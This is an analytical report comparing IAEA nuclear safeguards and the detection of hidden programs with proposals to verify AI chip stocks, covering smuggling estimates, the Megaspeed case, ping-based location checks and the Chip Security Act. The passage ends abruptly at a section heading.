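The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body, has more experience than any other organization in tracking declared items while looking for undeclared sites. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on their nuclear material. For about two decades, these checks consisted almost entirely of accounting. The IAEA began to look systematically for undeclared activities only after Iraq had run a secret weapons program while its declared accounts balanced.

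### Accounting for declared material

INFCIRC/153, an IAEA document from 1972, is the template for most safeguards agreements. It covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, but most of its procedures concern declared material. Accounting is the main method, and seals and cameras support it.

Accounting begins by dividing a state's nuclear industry into material balance areas. Each is a plant, or part of one, where the operator can measure what enters and leaves and periodically take stock of what is inside. The operator keeps a ledger, the state reports the totals, and inspectors check them against their own measurements. The difference between the ledger and the stocktake is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

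MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a facility starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and measures 518 kg at the end, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. Receipts here include anything the facility produces, and shipments include measured waste.

The significance of 2 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) depends on the material's form. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary distinguishes individually identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as powder, liquid or gas. For items, MUF should be zero, and any other figure should be investigated. For bulk material, some MUF is normal because no measurement is exact.

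Inspectors cannot measure everything at every visit, so they use seals and cameras to preserve what they already know. They can check a reactor's fuel, seal the reactor, and not need to check the fuel again until the operator next opens the core, which may be 18 months later. Some Canadian-designed reactors refuel while running, and inspectors cannot reach the fuel until it arrives in the storage pool. Whitlock describes how the IAEA had monitors and fuel-bundle counters built into these plants to track the fuel on its way to the pool. The IAEA calls an unbroken record of this kind "continuity of knowledge".

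The agency measures success in significant quantities, each roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components: 7–10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and up to a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors visit more often where the time is shorter. A chip verifier could set its schedule the same way. If the smallest violation that matters is 5,000 H100s running for 90 days, an annual count of the chips could come long after the training run finished, while a monthly count could take place while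 it was still under way.

### Ten significant quantities of measurement error

Bulk accounting is hardest at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Some of the material sticks to pipes and filters, where operators can only estimate it. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when such a plant closes its balance. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to separate around 8 tonnes of plutonium a year:

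1% × 8,000 kg = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities

The 80 kg is a standard deviation, so a plant would often report a MUF of that size even if nobody had taken any material. Suppose inspectors set their alarm so that it goes off 5% of the time when nothing is missing. If someone takes 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm rises only to about 6%. It reaches 95% only if they take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

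Closing the material balance every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. If the 1% uncertainty still applied, which is optimistic, one month's error would be about 7 kg, and the loss of 8 kg in that month would trigger the alarm about a third of the time. But with twelve tests a year, a plant with no theft would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A theft of 8 kg in twelve equal parts would still be very hard to notice. Inspectors therefore have to rely heavily on cameras, seals and checks on how operators run the plant.

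Chip accounting mostly avoids this problem because finished chips can be counted individually. Counting items also lets inspectors detect discrepancies by testing a small sample. If 50 of 1,000 fuel assemblies in a store are dummies, inspectors who test 60 at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The same arithmetic applies to chips and their serial numbers, so inspectors would have reason to question a discrepancy at a cloud firm rather than accept it as a tolerable error. But sampling from the operator's list cannot find items that were never on it.

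The IAEA calls this the difference between correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if the state has left nothing out.

### How hidden programs came to light

Iraq's declaration was largely correct but badly incomplete. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel in place. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. An Iraqi defector described a secret project to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets, a method most specialists thought obsolete. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a site they had been kept out of, and in September another team found documents on weapon design in Baghdad. Iraq had done some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings that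 inspectors visited, much as a data center operator might run undeclared racks in a declared facility.

Iraq had also planned to use its declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash project to extract the highly enriched uranium from that fuel and make one bomb before inspectors could respond. The Gulf War interrupted the work. Accounting could not have prevented Iraq from diverting the fuel, though it might have revealed the diversion at the next inspection.

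North Korea made its false declaration at the start of its safeguards agreement, reporting in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant, and laboratories analyzed the isotopes in them. After separation, one plutonium isotope slowly decays into americium, so chemists can estimate when the separation took place. The results pointed to several operations over different years, and therefore to more plutonium than North Korea had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two apparent waste sites that North Korea had tried to conceal. When the IAEA demanded access in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the NPT.

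Syria never declared the reactor it was building in the desert near the Euphrates. It had no cooling tower because it drew water from the river through buried pipes, and Syria hid its familiar shape with extra walls and a roof. Israel identified the reactor from intelligence that included photographs taken inside, and bombed it in September 2007. The IAEA began to investigate only after the United States published some of the photographs the following April. When inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had already demolished the remains and put up another building, but samples from the site contained particles of processed uranium. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

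In August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, made public Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Outside analysts then identified it in satellite images, and IAEA officials visited in February 2003. Iran argued that it had not yet needed to declare the plant. Under the original rule, a state had to provide design information only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, and none had arrived.

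In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow. A few days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been following its construction. Iran had probably realized this before it told the IAEA.

The first warning in these five cases never came from a gap in the material balance. North Korea comes closest, because inspectors found the evidence at a declared plant, but that evidence came from the chemistry of the samples. People or national intelligence services exposed the other four. Facility detection was therefore the binding layer in the evidential sense.

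Accounting still mattered. Iraq spent years and a great deal of money enriching its own uranium partly because inspectors were watching the fuel it already had. A state that took material from its declared stock would have risked a discrepancy in its accounts, and none of the five cases involved one. These cases also include only programs that somebody found, so they may exaggerate how reliably informants and spies find secret sites.

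### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA responded to Iraq and North Korea with a reform effort in 1993 that led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, INFCIRC/540. Besides its nuclear material, a state that adopts the protocol has to report its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. It also has to report exports of certain equipment and materials. These include exports of very pure graphite, which some reactors need, if more than 30 tonnes a year goes to one country.

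Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to places they could not routinely visit before. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site and want to see another building there. They may take environmental samples at locations the IAEA chooses, to look for traces of nuclear work. The protocol does not authorize them to search a whole country at will, and it forbids "mechanistic or systematic" checking of the new declarations. Access is mainly for resolving a question or an inconsistency, so the IAEA first needs grounds for suspicion. These often come from satellite images, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites the agency's use of them as a precedent for finding data centers.

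A separate change dealt with the loophole behind Iran's argument over Natanz. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked states to supply design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. An AI agreement could have the same loophole if it required owners to declare data centers only when chips arrived. Requiring notice before construction would make an undeclared building a violation while it was still empty.

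For a state with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. To do so it must have found no sign of three things:

- diversion of declared material
- undeclared production at declared facilities
- undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state

The broader conclusion therefore means only that a thorough evaluation found no indication that a country's declarations were incomplete, and the agency acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance. According to figures from the early 2020s on the Japanese disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 72 countries and was still evaluating 60 others. For another 45 countries, which had no Additional Protocol in force, it could conclude only that declared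 material remained in peaceful use.

Once the IAEA has reached the broader conclusion for a country, it can reduce its routine checks at some declared facilities there. Used fuel, for example, is less worrying in a country that shows no sign of a secret plant for extracting plutonium from it. Confidence that a country has no hidden facilities has thus allowed the agency to do less counting of declared material. With AI chips, the hope is the reverse, that good accounting would make it unnecessary to search for data centers.

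### Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025

Shortly before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA had an unusually precise account of the most sensitive material there. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the stock and estimated the rest from earlier operating records. At 60% enrichment, the unverified 8 kg would contain 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The whole stock would contain about 265 kg, between ten and eleven significant quantities.

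The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of that month, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. The two sides agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November 2025. New American and Israeli attacks began in February 2026. In June the IAEA reported that it could not provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile. The uncertainty had grown from a fifth of a significant quantity to more than ten significant quantities, although nobody had shown that Iran had diverted any material.

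At the IAEA's board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that continuity of knowledge had been lost for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Inspectors would normally verify highly enriched material every month (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran says it cannot discuss resuming inspections while the American president threatens further attacks.

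Because the accounts are out of date, the IAEA has had to rely on the kinds of evidence used to find hidden sites. In February 2026 it told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March that it believed a significant amount was still there. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the IAEA and Western powers think most of the stock is intact. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program. These assessments may be right, but to verify the amount, inspectors would have to weigh the uranium rather than rely on images of the tunnel entrance.

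Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, so it could not check the plant even though Iran had declared it.

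If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever uranium Iran shows them. If they found 400 kg, the missing 41 kg would be about one significant quantity, and it might be buried under rubble, lost in an explosion or hidden elsewhere. Weighing the remaining uranium might never establish what happened to the rest.

An earlier Iranian case is a closer match for chips because it concerns manufactured items. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that monitored its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal. A report by the IAEA (2025) concludes that the agency lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and two of their main parts, and that this knowledge could not be restored. Centrifuges are as countable as chips, but once Iran could make them without inspectors watching, a later count would cover only the ones it chose to present. A few months without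 monitoring at a chip factory could leave the same gap in a chip record, and adding more serial numbers afterwards would not fill it.

Better evidence has not led to a solution either. In June 2025, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and in September 2026 it voted 23–3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which both hold vetoes, opposed the decision.

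### How far the analogy reaches

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND working paper on verifying AI agreements, finds plausible similarities between the two problems. Both involve monitoring governments as well as companies, protecting secrets, dealing with well-resourced cheats and checking nationwide inventories of items with innocent uses. Baker also expects states to accept less costly verification for AI, at least while they consider its risks a lower priority. With enough preparation, Baker argues, the difficulties would be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly if they became more willing. Nuclear safeguards developed in much the same way, though governments agreed to close the gaps only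 after the discovery in Iraq.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted individually, which avoids the 80 kg problem, and because they come from far fewer sources. Uranium ore is common, and full safeguards apply only after the uranium has been refined, so a state with its own mine can build up a separate supply. A state without an advanced chip factory cannot do this with AI chips. Accounting could therefore limit hidden stocks of chips more tightly than it limited hidden uranium, at least until a cheating state learned to make competitive chips itself.

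The main disadvantage is that chips emit nothing distinctive. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and processing them leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). If a state removes the chips from a building before inspectors arrive, swabbing the walls will not show that the chips were there. Nor can inspectors date a training run from swabs, as they dated North Korea's plutonium from samples.

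Chips leave no lasting trace comparable to uranium particles, which matters more for proving what a secret site was than for discovering it. The defector in Iraq and the exiles who exposed Natanz revealed secrets without radiation detectors, and people who build or staff a secret data center could do the same. In Syria, however, uranium particles helped the IAEA support an accusation after the building was gone. A chip verifier would have to reach the site while the hardware was still there, or rely on documents and witnesses.

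*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that nothing similar exists for detecting harmful outcomes from AI systems. This is a fair point about how a model will behave, but it does not apply to counting chips, which is a physical check.

AI chips are also used in ordinary industry. A plutonium reprocessing plant has few possible purposes, so finding an undeclared one is strong evidence of a violation. Most data centers have legitimate uses, so inspectors would face more false alarms than the IAEA does, and companies would have more commercial secrets to protect during inspections.

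Chips also lose their value within years, while uranium-235 keeps for hundreds of millions of years. If frontier training runs continue to grow fivefold a year, a fixed stock of hidden chips will be worth a twenty-fifth as much relative to the frontier after two years. An error in the first count of chips would then matter less each year, unlike an error in counting plutonium. But if a state wants one particular dangerous ability, better algorithms make its old chips more useful for that purpose. And if an agreement froze the size of training runs, hidden chips would hardly fall behind.

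The IAEA also offers little precedent for comprehensive checks on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement. Both are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so they choose which of their facilities are eligible for safeguards. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions for 2024 about the five nuclear-weapon states covered only selected facilities.

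New START, the US–Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, is a better precedent for checks between rivals. Each side listed every missile and heavy bomber covered by the treaty under a unique identifier, and inspectors could compare the markings with the list at up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Each country had hundreds of missiles and bombers to list, whereas a chip record would have to cover millions of processors, most of them in private hands.

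## Registered chips that go missing after sale

A chip registry would work much like the New START lists. It would list each chip's serial number, model, owner and address, and owners would report every time they sold, moved or scrapped a chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends combining a central registry with technical checks on where the chips are.

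US export officials have "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export, writes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Nvidia knows which companies it sold to, and customs offices have records of what crossed a border, but that information often doesn't show where the chips went next.

### How chips leave the record

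American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but they rarely make them in the United States and often don't sell them directly to the user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on the way. In an interview with Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes each of these sales as an opportunity for smuggling. American police also find it hard to intervene because most chips never enter the United States.

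In the largest case so far, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a shell buyer. According to the indictment, the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers, and brokers moved most of them to China. A registry that recorded only the buyer and the delivery address would have looked complete. Prosecutors also allege that the group set up non-working replica servers for inspectors to find.

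Labels are no more reliable. In a Texas case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors described warehouse workers replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fake brand. An inspector can detect both tricks by switching a server on and reading the chips' identities electronically, but that takes longer than a visual check.

Even when an installation is genuine, an inspection confirms only where the chips are on the day of the visit. Nvidia staff had to inspect the site for one broker's order because it was so large, at 2,400 chips, yet Epoch AI lists those chips among the alleged diversions.

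Cloud companies are harder to screen than shell buyers because they have real data centers and a good reason to order tens of thousands of chips. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used trade data, company filings and Chinese government records to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined who owns an importer that bought $4.6 billion of chips.

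### Estimating what nobody recorded

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips for sale inside China.

The first calculation starts with alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this figure for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China. It then scales the result up for smuggling that nobody detected. A rough version shows how this works. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware was diverted, so take 75% of its 141,000 H100e. Take half of the 111,000 H100e that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, cannot account for, and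 all 30,000 from the smaller cases. Then apply Epoch AI's median figures of 80% for the accuracy of reports and 25% for the share of smuggling detected:

(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is the share of smuggling that investigators have found. The rough total would be only about 190,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80%, but about 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI considers that whole range plausible. Its median of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), because catching a repeat offender in either often exposes earlier offenses. The analogy is reasonable, but there is no direct evidence that chip smuggling has a similar rate.

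The second calculation does not use the detection rate. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise, and reporters can count the vendors. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 vendors each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips in 2024, and it adjusts for chips that bypass these vendors. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two results are encouragingly close, but they are not fully independent. Both rely on investigative journalism, and some of the same chips may appear in both. Averaging them gives a narrower interval than either has alone, which is justified only if their errors are unrelated. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

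Two earlier estimates were lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for CNAS covering 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended it to 2025. Epoch AI compares them with its own:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
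| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in how powerful the smuggled chips were than in how many there were. For 2025, ChinaTalk's figures imply about 1.4 H100e per smuggled chip and Epoch AI's about 1.7, because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

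Epoch AI's figure for 2025 averages 40,000 H100e a month, enough for eight clusters of 5,000 H100s. An agreement that tracked new chips no better than US export controls did that year would let U, the stock of unaccounted compute, grow very quickly. The rate may have changed since. Epoch AI notes that investigators have broken up several big operations, but Feldgoise and colleagues judged in October 2026 that enforcement was still struggling.

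### Fifty thousand missing GPUs

Megaspeed is the clearest public example of what chip accounting can reveal. Epoch AI quotes reporting by Bloomberg that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the hardware at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000:

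136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs

More than a third of the imports are therefore unexplained. Epoch AI thinks most of the missing chips are Blackwells, which would give them about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. That is more than the 20 small clusters in Scher and Thiergart's example would need.

The IAEA calls this kind of gap in nuclear accounting "material unaccounted for," and as with nuclear material, the gap alone does not prove diversion. The missing chips might be in China, but they might also be in storage, at a site Nvidia did not visit, or with a buyer who acquired them legally. Some of the difference could come from comparing counts made on different dates, or from converting whole racks into numbers of GPUs. Someone would have to find the chips to know which explanation is right, and the two counts do not show where to look.

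Megaspeed's internal records have not settled the matter. Reuters reviewed documents on about $13.3 billion of the company's deals from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes them as a mixture of contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so the total doesn't reliably show how many chips the company bought. Many of the deals were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which was paying for computing capacity in data centers outside China.

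InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report, reports that the documents do not identify the final users or prove that any hardware entered China. In late November, the US government put Megaspeed and Apex on a trade blacklist over fears of diversion. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never broke US export rules.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026), and the Justice and Commerce departments are still investigating. Attorney General Todd Blanche says prosecutors have not found evidence of a crime by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

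The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of the H100e in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and no court had ruled on either case when Epoch AI published the list in April 2026. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers in China. By contrast, in the Texas case involving a company called Hao Global, a plea agreement supports the claim that 1,776 H100s reached China. The evidence that smuggling happens is strong, but most of the estimated volume comes from unproven allegations and a guess about how much investigators missed.

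Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgment that smugglers had taken advanced Nvidia chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

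### Asking a chip where it is

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five ways to do this in *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET report: visiting the site, having owners mail chips in, inspecting by video, using inventory software and locating chips remotely. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only site visits and ping-based verification, a kind of remote check, met all four criteria.

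In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 1 millisecond, the signal has traveled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is at most 100 km away. (A radio link is faster and would raise the limit to about 150 km.)

If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 15 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km by fiber, which rules out mainland China, nearly 2,000 km away. IAPS therefore considers the method precise enough for export controls, although even a reply within 1 millisecond does not show which side of the Malaysian border the chip is on. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but this method is harder to fake because nobody can make a signal arrive faster than physics allows.

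A slow reply, however, is weak evidence that a chip has moved, because busy networks and indirect cable routes add delay and can make a chip in the right building look much farther away than it is. The verifier needs enough trusted servers near the declared sites for honest owners to pass the check.

Silence is a bigger problem, because a chip cannot reply if it is broken, switched off or disconnected. Avellar also points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for IAPS, that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, before they are installed. If a registry covers a million chips and 2% are silent in any month for innocent reasons, the verifier has 20,000 silent chips to explain, and 5,000 stolen ones could be hard to spot among them. They would be much easier to notice if all 5,000 belonged to one customer. A rule that owners must explain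 silent chips or present them for inspection would help, but it would require many visits to look at broken hardware.

The server also has to know that the right chip is replying. A chip can prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, but Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract the key, which would let another device reply in its place. They propose recognizing each GPU by its own hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small tests.

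Chips sold before any requirement takes effect are another gap. Avellar notes that a software update could extend ping-based checks to many of them, because the checks can use authentication features the chips already have. But anyone who has diverted a chip has a strong incentive not to install the update.

Despite these weaknesses, CSET's cost comparison favored pings. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise still recommends inspections for following up suspicious results. Avellar similarly suggests starting with pings and sending inspectors, or arranging a video tour, when something looks wrong. A video tour is cheaper than a visit, but an owner could stage it or fake the footage with AI.

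Avellar's report also covers checks on who is buying the chips and what they plan to do with them. Exporters could search company filings for hidden owners, or compare a customer's stated purpose with its actual line of business. A small firm that orders thousands of servers with nowhere to put them should fail such a check. These checks would happen before the chips leave the exporter, when they are still easy to stop, but cannot reveal what the buyer does later. Avellar also worries about the small budget and outdated technology of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, and suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of the work.

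A simpler method for goods in transit is to put tracking devices in the shipments. US authorities have secretly done this with selected shipments at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

These methods suit export enforcement better than they suit a verifier who hopes to stop looking for data centers. Feldgoise says that enforcement aims to find and disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible. Avellar similarly considers a check worthwhile if it makes cheating more expensive. The elimination argument works only if the record is nearly complete, which is a much higher standard. A ping can also show that a chip has stopped replying, but not where it went. Location verification would therefore make chip accounting much better at detecting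 that chips are missing, but someone would still have to find the building where they are running.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, uses data from servers and the delay in their communications to judge whether chips are at authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. Customers can then show US officials the identity and location of their chips during an audit. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery, and it is applying the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide.

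Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects Nvidia's compliance changes to affect its resale partners with business abroad, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites a Bloomberg report that describes the changes as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

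The tool's coverage is still small. Nvidia reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. A neocloud like Megaspeed would now have to use it, but a front company that buys and resells servers might not count as a neocloud. Nvidia could also change the requirement, since it is the company's own policy.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would write location checks into US law. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft also allows inspections of facilities or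 statements from companies instead of a ping. These options differ greatly in strength, since someone would still have to verify a company's statement about its own chips.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Its supporters hope to attach it to the annual defense bill. The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 7 December, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to act, citing Huang's testimony. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, also supports tracking chips and thinks three major bills could become law along with the next legislation Congress passes (EconoTimes, *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine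 How Chips Reached China*, 2026).

### Industry objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had privately agreed that the company could implement the requirements. He summarized their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

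Foster's account is secondhand, but Nvidia's own product, Fleet Intelligence, makes it hard to argue that locating chips is infeasible. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the product could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Nvidia has also objected that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, replies that the text rules out requiring any mechanism that would hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch. That answers the fear of remote shutdown, but it does less for foreign customers who dislike having an American company know where their hardware is, and who may look for another supplier.

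Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. For example, a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The scale objection is weaker now, because export enforcement does not require constant tracking and a check every few weeks could expose a missing shipment. The context objection is sound, because a chip in Singapore that a Chinese company rents remotely would pass every location check.

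## Chips hidden before an agreement takes effect

Registries and location checks cover only registered chips. A state that expects an agreement can set chips aside before the baseline inventory and leave them out of its declaration. Monitoring factories and shipments afterwards will not reveal them.

Later counts will not reveal them either. Suppose a state owns 10.3 million H100e when the agreement starts and declares 10 million. Over the next year it buys 2 million and scraps 500,000, all in front of inspectors. By the record it should now have 11.5 million, and inspectors count exactly that:

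10 million + 2 million − 0.5 million = 11.5 million

The state still has its 300,000 hidden H100e, and the accounts will balance every year after that because chips missing from the first count never cause a shortfall in later ones, as a registered chip that disappears in transit would. Chips also carry no chemical evidence like the kind that exposed North Korea's false 1992 declaration.

States would also have time to hide chips, since treaty negotiations are slow and hard to keep secret. Hiding them before the treaty takes effect might even be legal, in which case the first violation would be the false declaration.

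### Making the first count

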